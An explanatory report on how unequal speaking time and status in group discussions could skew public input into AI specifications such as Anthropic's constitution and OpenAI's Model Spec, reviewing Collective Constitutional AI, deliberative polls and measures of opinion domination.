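# How conversational dominance can distort public deliberation about AI values

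## How public deliberation reaches an AI specification

Companies that build AI models write down how those models should behave in a document called an AI specification, then train and test the models against it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. Since 2023, both companies have asked the public what such rules should contain, and other developers, including Meta, have asked panels of citizens broader questions about AI.

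Some of these exercises involve group discussion. In most groups, a few members do much of the talking, and some are listened to more readily than others because of their sex, race, education or position. A person's floor share is their speaking time divided by the group's total speaking time. Conversational dominance means having a much larger floor share, or getting much more attention, than the other members. If dominant speakers sway a group's conclusions, and a developer writes those conclusions into a specification, a few confident people could influence how a model answers everyone who uses it. Whether this can happen depends partly on whether the participants spoke to each other and what the organisers did with their views.

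### What a specification is and what training does with it

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of the Model Spec as a way for people to understand and discuss the choices behind a model's behaviour. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority. A small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, applies whatever a user or business customer asks for. A larger set of defaults determines the model's starting behaviour, which users and developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them. The model should generally oblige because the request outranks a low-level default against abuse. Public opinion has more influence on the defaults. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI warned that the higher a rule's authority, the less likely the company is to adopt a change from the public.

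Claude's constitution began in 2023 as a short list of principles. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) traces them to sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list with 79 pages of prose that explain the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants.

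In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's original training method, the developer assembles a large set of prompts with two possible answers to each. A grader model takes a principle from the constitution, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the answer that fits it better. The developer uses these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the main model towards answers with high scores. A principle therefore influences the model through individual comparisons, and has very little effect if no prompt is relevant to it.

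Anthropic now uses the constitution at more stages. It says Claude uses the document to produce training material for later models, including conversations in which the constitution might matter and rankings of possible answers. OpenAI uses a mix of training techniques and treats the Model Spec as a target. It tests its models on scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible, and concedes that the models in its products do not yet fully match the Spec. It is harder to say how closely a model obeys any one sentence. *C3AI* (2025) reviewed the field and found no existing study of how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle in it.

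A developer might ask outsiders to help partly because the choices in a specification depend on values, which technical skill does not settle. OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model can work out more mathematics on its own but cannot discover which trade-offs people ought to accept. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledged in 2023 that a written constitution exposes "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values". The research paper on the same project, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), adds the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept them if the procedure gave no party an arbitrary advantage. A loud voice is an arbitrary advantage, so by that standard conversational dominance is a defect even when it does not change the result.

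DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a talk by Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes public deliberation. She asked whether consultations that AI laboratories commission about themselves can be genuine oversight or are a sophisticated search for legitimacy. She pointed out that the laboratories set the agenda and that nobody has to follow the public's answers.

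### Assemblies, polls and statement voting

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll also has a random sample of people talk in small groups, but does not ask them to agree. Participants answer the same anonymous questionnaire before and after the discussion, and the organisers report how the answers changed. These polls supply much of the evidence on whether talkative or well-educated members pull the others towards their views.

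Online statement voting collects people's views without conversation. On Polis, an open-source platform, participants vote Agree, Disagree or Pass on short statements, most of them written by other participants, and can add their own. The software sorts voters into opinion groups by how they voted. Anthropic calls its exercise on Polis "an online deliberation process", and participants did consider one another's ideas, but they did not converse. Applying findings about who dominates a discussion to such a process therefore requires further argument.

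A complete route from the public to a trained model would have seven steps:

1. Organisers recruit participants, by lot or through a survey company.
2. They brief the participants on the subject, with written material, experts or a page of instructions.
3. Participants discuss the subject, in a room or by video.
4. Participants settle their answer under a decision rule, such as a majority vote, unanimity or private individual ballots.
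5. Somebody drafts the result as a text. This may be the participants, the organisers' staff or an AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine, which drafts a group statement from written opinions.
6. The developer translates the text into rules of the form that its training method needs.
7. The developer trains a model on the rules and, ideally, checks whether its behaviour changed.

Participants discuss and decide, and sometimes help with the drafting. The organisers and the developer handle the other stages, and they can also shift the result.

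### Collective Constitutional AI

In the best-documented process, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that designs ways for the public to influence technology, recruited 1,002 US adults through the survey company PureSpectrum. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not race, because the team depended on PureSpectrum's demographic tools. The organisers also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. In pilots without this screen, participants were confused and wrote off-topic or meaningless statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, citing an estimate that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. By that estimate, the screen still excluded a large minority of Americans.

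The participants began with 21 seed statements the organisers had written, seven of them modelled on Anthropic's constitution. Each person had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before adding a statement. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements by itself, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that training could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". It reworded some others so that it could keep them. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

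To choose among these, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis had found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. For a statement *s*, the measure multiplies the estimated probability that a random member of each group agrees:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

The effective cut-off was 0.723. A statement that 86% of each group likes scores 0.74 and goes in. If 95% of the larger group likes a statement but only 70% of the smaller group does, about 86% of all voters still approve, given the sizes of the groups, but the score is 0.67 and the statement stays out. Multiplying the groups' approval rates therefore gives each group something close to a veto, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. A view held by a few per cent of people gets no such protection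 if those people are scattered across both groups.

The team chose the cut-off mainly to produce a document that its training method could handle. It counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and added public statements in order of score until the public constitution also had 95. It then merged similar statements and reworded them to suit the grader model, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging kept an idea from gaining weight just because several people had typed it, but it also discarded evidence of what many people cared about. Anthropic wrote that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that it was unsure it had made the right choice.

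A statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights failed to reach consensus. So did one that put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. Anthropic left both out of the constitution, which gave the model no guidance on how to weigh one principle against another. The process skipped the disagreements that participants might have worked on in a live discussion.

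The team then trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. The public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it showed lower bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves the facts open. Anthropic calls that difference clear but small. The two models scored almost the same on tests of language understanding and school mathematics. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct way to measure whether the public model followed the public's principles. Both models also trained on the same prompts, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts.

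One principle from the public process reached a commercial model. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* records that the company added an instruction, informed by that process, for its March 2024 models to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Abiri, a law professor, complains that the constitution of January 2026 never mentions the experiment and adopts none of its lessons. Anthropic sought comments on that document from outside experts and earlier Claude models. It has since questioned a far larger public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries who told the company what they wanted from AI. Asking customers about their hopes is still far from having them draft rules.

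### The other Alignment Assemblies

The Anthropic project was one of the Alignment Assemblies, a series of pilots that the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. The pilots varied in form, and the two with AI developers relied on online voting. In the OpenAI pilot, members of the US public used a wikisurvey, a survey to which respondents can add items, and produced a ranked list of the risks from language models that worried them most. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* page says that the list would inform model evaluations and release criteria. The list could affect which models a company releases, but it does not set rules for how a model should behave.

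One of the other pilots gathered views from participants in the White House's Summit for Democracy. Another was for Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which wanted advice on its generative AI policy, and another was for the Creative Commons Foundation, which wanted to know how to respond when developers train models on work under its licences. The pilot with Anthropic was the only one in the series that set out to write behavioural principles and ended with a trained model.

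The Collective Intelligence Project has since moved to a larger format, the Global Dialogues. It ran six in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*. Participants favoured transparency, explanation and a means of recourse, and they supported guardrails on personal agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. A developer would still have to turn these broad priorities into rules.

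### OpenAI and the Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving grants to outside teams to experiment with democratic processes for deciding what rules AI should follow. OODA Loop reported that a Collective Alignment team grew out of that programme, tasked with collecting public input on model behaviour and "encoding" it into OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the February 2025 version, mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 individuals reviewed how models behaved. OpenAI also says there that it wants to consider much broader public input in future.

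OpenAI described a more elaborate exercise in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to read English. Each participant worked alone through 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranking four candidate answers to each, explaining the ranking and scoring a set of criteria for a good answer. Participants didn't have to read the Model Spec, so OpenAI had to infer which rules their rankings supported. It built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

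OpenAI tried two ways of turning those gaps into amendments. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the Ranker closer to the crowd. The researcher caught points the automated method missed, such as the importance participants attached to indirect signs of suicidal intent. In an internal review, staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that no single conversation reveals. For example, a permissive rule about political content might look harmless in one exchange but allow manipulation at scale.

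OpenAI adopted some of the changes, deferred others and set others aside. Public input therefore changed the specification, but any effect on a model depends on how well later training follows the new text. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) went back to the criteria that the same participants had scored. Each person had rated six ready-made criteria for every prompt and could add others, but nobody saw what anyone else had added, so participants could not defer to one another or copy someone more confident. However, the design gave less weight to the criteria participants wrote themselves. In the fuller of the two scoring schemes, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. About 17 people worked on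 each prompt, so a ready-made criterion that everyone rated has a multiplier of about 2. A criterion written by a participant was rated only by its author and has a multiplier of 1, so at equal ratings it carries about half as much weight.

The shorter scheme keeps at most four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives in the pool. Here a perspective dominates because many people hold it, which can happen without any conversation. The researchers released both schemes as tools for measuring and debating how models behave, not as rules for OpenAI's models.

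### Forums in which people talked

In October 2023, Meta held a live-discussion forum on generative AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses the lab, reports on its *Science and Technology* page that 1,545 people attended and that the method was Deliberative Polling. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues published the results in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (April 2024). This kind of poll records opinions before and after discussion but does not produce agreed wording, so someone else must decide what rule, if any, a shift in opinion supports.

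A further forum in October 2024 covered questions closer to those an AI specification addresses. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants discussed how AI agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact.

In November 2025 Meta and the lab brought in Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports on 503 participants from the United States and India. They were comfortable with agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and wary of them for risky medical or financial ones, though more open to autonomy if the user had to give final approval. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and they preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture when asked, rather than guessing from location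 or language. A developer could easily write each of these findings into a specification. Meta describes the forum as a step towards understanding what people expect, but names no rule or model that changed because of it.

In the processes with a documented effect on an AI specification, participants voted, ranked and wrote without speaking to one another. Participants did speak in the company forums, but the public record does not show that those discussions affected a specification. OpenAI's grant experiments may include an exception, but nobody has traced a rule in Claude's constitution or the Model Spec to a live discussion among citizens. There is therefore no direct evidence that a domineering speaker has distorted an AI specification, nor any evidence that a live process would be safe from one. A designer who wants to add discussion has to reason from juries, deliberative polls on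 other subjects and group experiments.

### Assemblies that advise governments

Citizens have also deliberated about AI at length without focusing on a particular model. The University of Geneva and the AI Center of EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to the center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 40 people met in person for four days over two weekends and approved 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for human-made work. The participants addressed the proposals to political authorities and society at large.

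Inequality can enter a deliberation before anyone speaks, through the selection of participants. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered, 44.0% had a university-level education; among the 177 who were willing and able to attend, the share was 49.2%. A weighted draw, with replacements for those who dropped out, corrected the assembly's makeup, bringing the share to 37.5%. On the first day, the participants drew up their own rules, which included balanced speaking time. Someone would have to measure how long each participant spoke to know whether they achieved that balance.

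Public authorities are also the natural audience for other recent public deliberations and proposals. In October 2025, Stanford ran a national deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's law on AI in consumer decisions, with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 from Colorado, and control groups. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the law concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, rather than generative models. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of laboratories and governments, on how fast AI development should go. These bodies could influence developers through legislation or public pressure, but their recommendations do not pass through the steps that turn an opinion into a training rule.

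### Where a dominant participant could act

The openings differ with the format. In the table, "individual ranking" stands for the method that OpenAI used in 2025.

| Format | During the exchange | At the decision | In drafting and translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | A talkative or high-status member can steer which issues the group takes up and which arguments it hears | Members must agree on a text, so doubters face pressure from the room | Fluent writers can fix the wording before staff or officials receive it |
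| Deliberative poll | The same influence, mostly within one small group | Anonymous answers remove the pressure to conform in public, but persuasion carries over | Participants have no part; researchers and sponsors interpret the figures |
| Statement voting | No conversation, though a prolific writer can supply many of the statements | Every vote is private and counts once | Moderators delete, merge and reword |
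| Individual ranking | None, since participants work alone | Common views outweigh rare ones | Staff and models infer the rules, and the developer accepts or rejects them |

Unequal speaking time cannot have skewed Collective Constitutional AI, because there was no live discussion, but persistent and fluent participants still had advantages. Huang and colleagues describe a minimum number of votes that participants had to cast before writing a statement, but no maximum on the statements they could then submit. A persistent participant could therefore put more ideas to a vote than a casual one. Merging duplicates removed the advantage of repeating one idea, but not that of submitting many different ones. Moderators also removed statements too badly phrased to understand. Although they saved what they could, such a rule probably affects people with the least schooling most.

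Exposure to the statements was also uneven. Participants cast an average of about 38 votes each (Huang and colleagues report 34, which is the number of votes divided by the number of submitted statements). Moderators removed three quarters of what the public wrote, leaving 275 statements. The average participant judged at most about one in seven of these, and an algorithm chose which ones. The few people who moderated, merged and reworded the statements each had far more influence over the final text than any of the 1,002 participants.

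## Telling unequal talk, unequal influence and distortion apart

Suppose five people spend an hour discussing whether an AI specification should let a model answer questions about drug doses without first sending the user to a doctor. One of them talks for half the hour. The talk is unequal, but influence is unequal only if some members change the others' opinions more than the others change theirs. Distortion is the difference between the group's output and what its members would have supported if they had weighed the arguments without regard to who made them.

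Unequal talk, unequal influence and distortion can each happen without the other two. A member may talk at length and persuade nobody. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, analysed 9,810 speeches by 664 young Americans in an online deliberative poll. The participants Kim classed as advantaged (men, white people and the well educated) followed traditional standards of deliberation more closely when they spoke, but their opinions did not necessarily influence those of less advantaged members.

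Influence can also be unequal when everyone speaks for the same time. Kim describes an earlier experiment by Beauvais in which identical arguments carried less authority when they came from a character who appeared to be a woman. Measuring speaking time would not have revealed that difference. Unequal influence also doesn't always distort the result. If one of the five is a nurse who has seen patients misread dosage labels, the others may all move towards her opinion for a good reason.

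Distortion can occur even when nobody has more influence than anyone else. Five people who dislike quarrelling may each adjust their opinion towards what they think is the majority view, and agree on a rule that none of them would have chosen on the arguments alone.

### Why status brings talk and deference

Social scientists had recorded the link between rank and influence many times before they had a general explanation for it. *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971) collects examples from the previous two decades. On the ward rounds of a psychiatric hospital, the most passive resident doctor took part more than the most assertive nurse. In bomber crews, pilots had more influence over group decisions than navigators, and navigators had more than gunners. This was true even when the pilot was wrong, and even when the task was inventing a story,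 which had nothing to do with flying.

Their explanation, status characteristics theory, is part of the wider expectation states theory, which holds that people form expectations about how well each group member will perform, and that these expectations shape who speaks and who gives way. A diffuse status characteristic is a trait such as sex, race or education. People value one version of the trait above another and associate it with both particular skills and general qualities such as intelligence. A specific status characteristic, such as reading ability, creates expectations about only one kind of task.

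The process has four steps:

1. Members notice that they differ on a characteristic. A professor, for example, is sitting beside a cleaner.
2. They treat the difference as relevant to the task unless they already believe that it is irrelevant.
3. They expect better contributions from the person with the higher status.
4. They act on that expectation. They ask the professor's opinion more often, rate the answers more highly and give way when they disagree, while the professor volunteers more opinions.

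Berger and colleagues call the second step the burden of proof and regard it as perhaps the strongest assumption in the theory. People do not expect a professor to beat a student at basketball, because they already believe academic rank and athletic ability are unrelated. Few people have settled beliefs about who is good at judging how an AI model should behave. Under the theory, a professor's title would therefore count in a discussion of that question until somebody gave the group a reason to ignore it.

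The theory also suggests that talkative members may not owe their influence to how much they talk. High expectations of them could have produced both the talk and the influence. If so, giving everyone equal time would leave much of the deference in place.

In an experiment by Moore, which Berger and colleagues describe, a machine controlled all communication, so neither partner could talk more than the other. Moore told 45 students at a junior college that their unseen partner came from a high school, and another 40 that their partner came from Stanford. Each student judged whether a pattern of small rectangles contained more black or more white, a question with no clear answer. The student made a first choice, saw what was supposedly the partner's choice, and then made a final one. Students who believed they had more education than their partner changed their answers less often than those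 who believed they had less.

Moore also told about half of the students that people from the higher-status school were better at the task. This made no significant difference, as the burden of proof assumption predicts. The experiment is good evidence that status alone can produce deference, but the students could not hear each other's reasons. In a real discussion, a high-status member who argued weakly might get less deference.

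*Status Organizing Processes* (Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch, 1980) limits the theory to groups whose members share responsibility for an outcome and believe that some outcomes are better than others. A citizens' assembly that has to agree on a rule fits well. A deliberative poll fits less well because its members don't have to reach a joint answer. The theory also applies less to a discussion of values if the members think that no answer is better than another. Groups outside these limits may still be unequal, but the theory makes no prediction about them.

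Their review finds that when members differ in status outside the group, a ranking within it seems to appear at once, though it is weaker among people who know each other well. It also finds that strangers who begin with equal status still develop stable inequalities in talk and influence. Choosing five people of the same sex, class and education would therefore not prevent one of them from dominating.

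### The objection to "reasoned" speech

Status theory concerns who gets a hearing, while another group of critics objects to the standards by which listeners judge what they hear. Classic or "old" deliberation, as Bachtiger and Beste summarise it, calls for rational argument, listening, reflection, respect and sincerity. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas hoped that under these conditions only the "unforced force of the better argument" would prevail. The critics reply that people learn to recognise a "better argument" in an unequal society, and that the standards they learn favour the advantaged.

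In passages from *Against Deliberation* (1997) that Levine reproduces, the political theorist Lynn Sanders argues that appeals to deliberation suggest reserve, caution and selflessness, and that these associations probably weaken its claim to be democratic. She writes that some citizens are "better than others at articulating their arguments in rational, reasonable terms", so they appear to be deliberating already, while other people seem to need improvement before anyone takes them seriously.

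*Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) sets out arguments by the theorists Nancy Fraser and Iris Marion Young. Fraser argued that people cannot put social inequality aside by agreeing to talk as if they were equals, because habits such as men interrupting women persist. Young observed that most discussions favour men by rewarding assertive, confrontational speech over tentative or conciliatory speech. She added that a strict preference for formal reasons disadvantages people who usually argue by telling stories or describing their experience.

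In the discussion about drug doses, one member might say that adults have a right to information about their own treatment. Another might describe how her father misread a website and halved his pills. Her story contains a reason for caution, but a note-taker could easily record the first statement as a principle and hers as an anecdote. The risk is greater when the output is an AI specification, because a developer needs general rules and the first speaker has already supplied one.

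Researchers can build the same preference into their measurements. Kim cites a study of Europolis, a deliberative poll on European Union policy, in which working-class participants scored lower on an index of deliberative quality. They justified their opinions, but lost points mainly because they did not mention the global economy. The index treated such mentions as a sign of concern for the common good.

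*Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* extends the objection by arguing that a fair exchange of reasons is not enough, and that institutions must also find and correct hermeneutic injustice. People suffer this injustice when their society lacks the shared concepts they need to make sense of their experience or explain it to others. Giving someone more speaking time will not help them describe a harm that nobody in the room has a name for.

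The evidence on reason-giving supports only part of the critics' case. Siu counted the reasons given with each statement in transcripts from five American deliberative polls. Gender and income did not predict the number of reasons. Groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons, as did groups with more white members. These results count against the claim that disadvantaged people cannot meet the standard, although they compare groups and do not show which individuals gave the reasons. They also do not test Young's main point, because counting reasons does not show whether listeners gave them equal weight.

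If the critics are right, distortion is also harder to detect. A listener may ignore a speaker's sex and class but still discount an argument because the speaker told it hesitantly, as a story. If women or people with less schooling argue this way more often, the result may be much the same as if the listener had discounted their arguments because of their sex or class.

### Innocent reasons for unequal talk

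People who know more about a subject often have more to say about it. In Siu's transcripts, groups whose members knew more about the subject beforehand made more statements backed by reasons. Following a well-informed member can be sensible, and status theory assumes that members of a group with a shared task may legitimately adopt another person's answer if they think it is right. Deference becomes a problem when members follow someone for their status rather than their knowledge.

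For an AI specification, it helps to ask which questions a speaker's knowledge can inform. The nurse's experience is evidence of how patients misunderstand instructions, but not of how much risk an adult should be free to take. A member who relies on her experience to judge how patients misunderstand instructions is weighing an argument. The group could reasonably accept her view on that and still disagree with her about risk, but people who have just found her convincing may not notice that the subject has changed.

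Silence can be equally innocent. A member who agrees with the previous speaker may see no point in repeating the argument. The group loses no ideas as a result, but it may underestimate how many people hold that view. If one person speaks against the rule and two others silently agree, the opposition looks like one person instead of three. Private ballots correct this. Organisers can also ask members privately whether anyone expressed their view, which helps to distinguish people who were content to listen from people who gave up trying to speak.

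### Measuring talk and standing

Floor share is the simplest measure of talk, but the result depends on what counts as speech and whose speech goes into the total. Archibeque, Genz and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Measures of Equity in Small Groups*, studied video of two groups of four students. They counted pauses shorter than 0.3 seconds as speech, and treated a student as speaking if the researcher could hear them or someone was listening to them. Justin, who belonged to both groups, spoke for a similar proportion of each session (35% and 38%). His floor share among the students rose from 42% to 64% because the other students said much less in the second session. A high floor share may therefore reflect other people's silence as much as how much the speaker talks.

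A Gini coefficient, which economists use for income, summarises inequality across the whole group. Take the difference in speaking time between every pair of members and add up these differences, ignoring their signs. Then divide by the number of members times the group's total speaking time:

G = (sum of differences between all pairs) ÷ (*n* × total speaking time)

A coefficient of 0 means that everyone spoke for the same time. If one person does all the talking, the coefficient is (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 0.75 in a group of four. In the first student group, the members spoke for 10%, 15%, 24% and 35% of the session, which gives a coefficient of 0.25. In the second, they spoke for 4%, 5%, 12% and 38%, which gives 0.46. The coefficient would stay the same if the quietest and most talkative members changed places. An organiser who wants to know whether men spoke more than women, or graduates more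 than non-graduates, must therefore also compare floor shares between those categories.

Totals also don't show when people spoke. Archibeque and colleagues divided each session into intervals of roughly 100 seconds and scored how equal the talk was in each, so they could see the group's balance change during a session. They also noticed that one student, Jessica, gradually spoke less. Timing matters because someone who speaks mainly in the first ten minutes may settle which questions the group discusses and still finish with an average floor share.

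Counting turns adds information about who controls the conversation. *Sex and Power in Interaction* (1985) describes a speaking turn as a platform for pursuing one's aims and stopping someone else from getting a message across. A member who takes many short turns may therefore steer a discussion more than one who makes a single long speech. An interruption is an attempt to take over before the current speaker has finished. A count of interruptions has to exclude brief signs of agreement, which can encourage the speaker to continue.

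Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) distinguish voice from authority in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*. Share of speaking time and number of turns measure voice. Researchers often measure authority by asking each member to privately name the most influential person, then counting the votes. The votes show who had standing in the group, but not whose arguments changed anyone's mind. Berger and colleagues cite early studies in which people's ratings of a performance depended on their previous opinion of the performer, regardless of objective measurements. Members may likewise vote for someone only because they expect men or professors to be influential.

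Siu linked talk to opinion change directly. For each participant, she averaged the pre-discussion opinions of the rest of the group, giving more weight to people who talked more. She then tested whether participants moved towards that weighted average, allowing for their own starting opinion and their knowledge. This test can detect a dominant speaker of any sex or class, but it cannot show whether people were swayed by the speaker's status or arguments.

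### Measuring movement in opinion

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues place every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. They calculate their measures for each group-issue pair, meaning one group's opinions on one issue. The advantaged members are men, or people whose education or income is above the median for the whole poll. The researchers examine these three advantages separately and in combination.

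Homogenization is a fall in the spread of opinion:

H = s₁ − s₂

s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the group's opinions before and after discussion. The standard deviation measures how far opinions typically lie from the average. H can reach 0.5 if a group begins evenly split between 0 and 1 and ends in complete agreement. H is negative if members' opinions move further apart.

Opinion domination is movement of the group's average towards the side on which the advantaged members started:

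D = R × (mean after − mean before)

R is +1 if the advantaged members' average was above the whole group's average before the discussion, and −1 if it was below. A positive D therefore means the group moved in the advantaged members' direction. Luskin and colleagues call a negative D "opposition". If the advantaged members began exactly at the group's average, D has no value, because the group cannot move towards a position it already holds.

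A related measure, polarization, is based on the same change in the average, but the change is positive when the group moves towards the nearer end of the scale. A group can polarize without moving towards its advantaged members, for example when those members began closer to the middle than everyone else.

### A group of five

In the earlier example of the proposed rule on drug doses, 0 means complete opposition and 1 means complete support. The two advantaged members start at 0.8 and 0.9, and the others start at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. After the discussion, the advantaged members have not moved, while the others have moved to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6.

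The group's average rises from 0.58 to 0.66. The advantaged members began with an average of 0.85, which is above 0.58, so R is +1:

D = 0.66 − 0.58 = +0.08

The standard deviation falls from about 0.23 to 0.16, so H is about 0.07. The group has moved towards its advantaged members and become more uniform.

These figures could come from two very different discussions. In one, the advantaged members are a lawyer and a company director who repeat that people deserve straight answers, and the others give way because they assume that such people know best. In the other, the same two members report that patients who cannot get an answer from a model often guess the dose, and the others change their minds because the evidence is good. The opinions before and after are the same in both discussions, as are D and H, but deference distorts only the first.

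To separate the two cases, a researcher would need to know where the group would have ended up without the deference. Luskin and colleagues use a stricter standard, the opinion each person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and acknowledge that nobody can observe it. If the group's average by that standard was 0.66, the discussion corrected an error of 0.08. If it was 0.58, the group started at the right average and the discussion created the error. If it was 0.50, the discussion doubled an existing error.

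Some healthy discussions may also produce a positive D. Luskin and colleagues argue that people who have paid little attention to an issue tend to stay near the middle of the scale, and as they learn more, they may move towards better-informed members who already held firmer opinions. Where social inequality has already pulled a group too far towards the views of its advantaged members, a good discussion brings it back, making D negative. The researchers expected these tendencies roughly to balance, and found averages close to zero across 2,601 group-issue pairs.

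D also depends on how a researcher defines advantage. If a woman with little schooling and a low income dominates the group, her influence could make D positive, negative or zero. And if a talkative member prevents the group from discussing an issue, the questionnaire may not cover it.

### Other ways to define domination

D combines two movements that a researcher may want to see separately. Let M_d be the average change among the less advantaged members and M_a the average change among the advantaged. Both are positive when the change is in the direction in which the advantaged members started, relative to the rest. If *d* is the proportion of the group that is less advantaged, then:

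D = *d* × M_d + (1 − *d*) × M_a

In the group of five, *d* is 0.6, M_d is about 0.133 and M_a is 0, which again gives 0.08.

Luskin and colleagues discuss two alternatives. The first, D′, gives the two sides equal weight whatever their numbers:

D′ = ½ × (M_d + M_a)

The second, D″, compares how far each side moved:

D″ = ½ × (|M_d| − |M_a|) × Q

The vertical bars mean the sign is ignored. Q is +1 if the less advantaged members moved towards the advantaged side and −1 if they moved away from it. When the two sides moved towards each other, D″ is positive if the less advantaged members moved further.

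The table shows all three measures for groups of five. The first three rows use the starting opinions from the example above. In the last row, one less advantaged member starts at 0.2 and four advantaged members start at 0.8.

| What happens | D | D′ | D″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The less advantaged move up as in the example; the advantaged stay put | +0.080 | +0.067 | +0.067 |
| Everyone moves up, the less advantaged by 0.05 and the advantaged by 0.10 | +0.070 | +0.075 | −0.025 |
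| The less advantaged move up by 0.10; the advantaged move down by 0.15 | 0 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| All five members finish at 0.6 | −0.080 | +0.100 | +0.100 |

In the second row, the whole group moves towards the advantaged side, so D is positive. D″ is negative because the advantaged members move further than the others, perhaps after hearing new evidence that supports what they already believed. In the last row, the single less advantaged member moves twice as far as each of the others, which makes D′ and D″ positive. D is negative because four people moving down by 0.2 outweigh one person moving up by 0.4.

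Luskin and colleagues prefer D because they are interested in the opinion of the whole group. D also suits a developer who plans to use the group's average when revising a specification. An organiser who wants to know whether some members gave way more than others also needs M_d and M_a. In the third row, D is zero even though all five people changed their minds.

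## What deliberative polls show about who moves whom

D can be zero because two movements within a group cancelled out. An average D across many groups can hide more, because groups that moved towards their advantaged members offset groups that moved away from them. Most of the evidence on who moves whom consists of such averages from deliberative polls, and they are close to zero. This is encouraging for anyone who wants citizens to discuss how AI models should behave, but averages near zero could have causes other than careful weighing of arguments.

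### Twenty-one polls

Luskin and colleagues analysed polls held between 1994 and 2009. Eleven were in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union and one each in Australia, Bulgaria and China. Participants discussed subjects such as crime, health care, foreign policy and whether Australia should become a republic. The article's text gives totals of 5,736 participants in 372 small groups, but these leave out a 2009 European poll. Its table lists 6,084 participants in 397 groups, and the 2,601 group-issue pairs cover all 397 groups.

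Opinion domination occurred in 44.7% to 48.5% of pairs, depending on whether the researchers defined advantage by sex, education, income or all three. In the remaining pairs, the group's average moved away from the advantaged members' starting position or did not move. The average D was +0.008 for sex, −0.013 for education, almost exactly zero for income and −0.015 for the three combined.

These are very small movements. Imagine a group of twenty whose advantaged members start out more supportive than the rest. If three people each lower their support by 0.1, D is −0.015. (The article adds that if only two people did so, D would be −0.10, but the arithmetic gives −0.010.)

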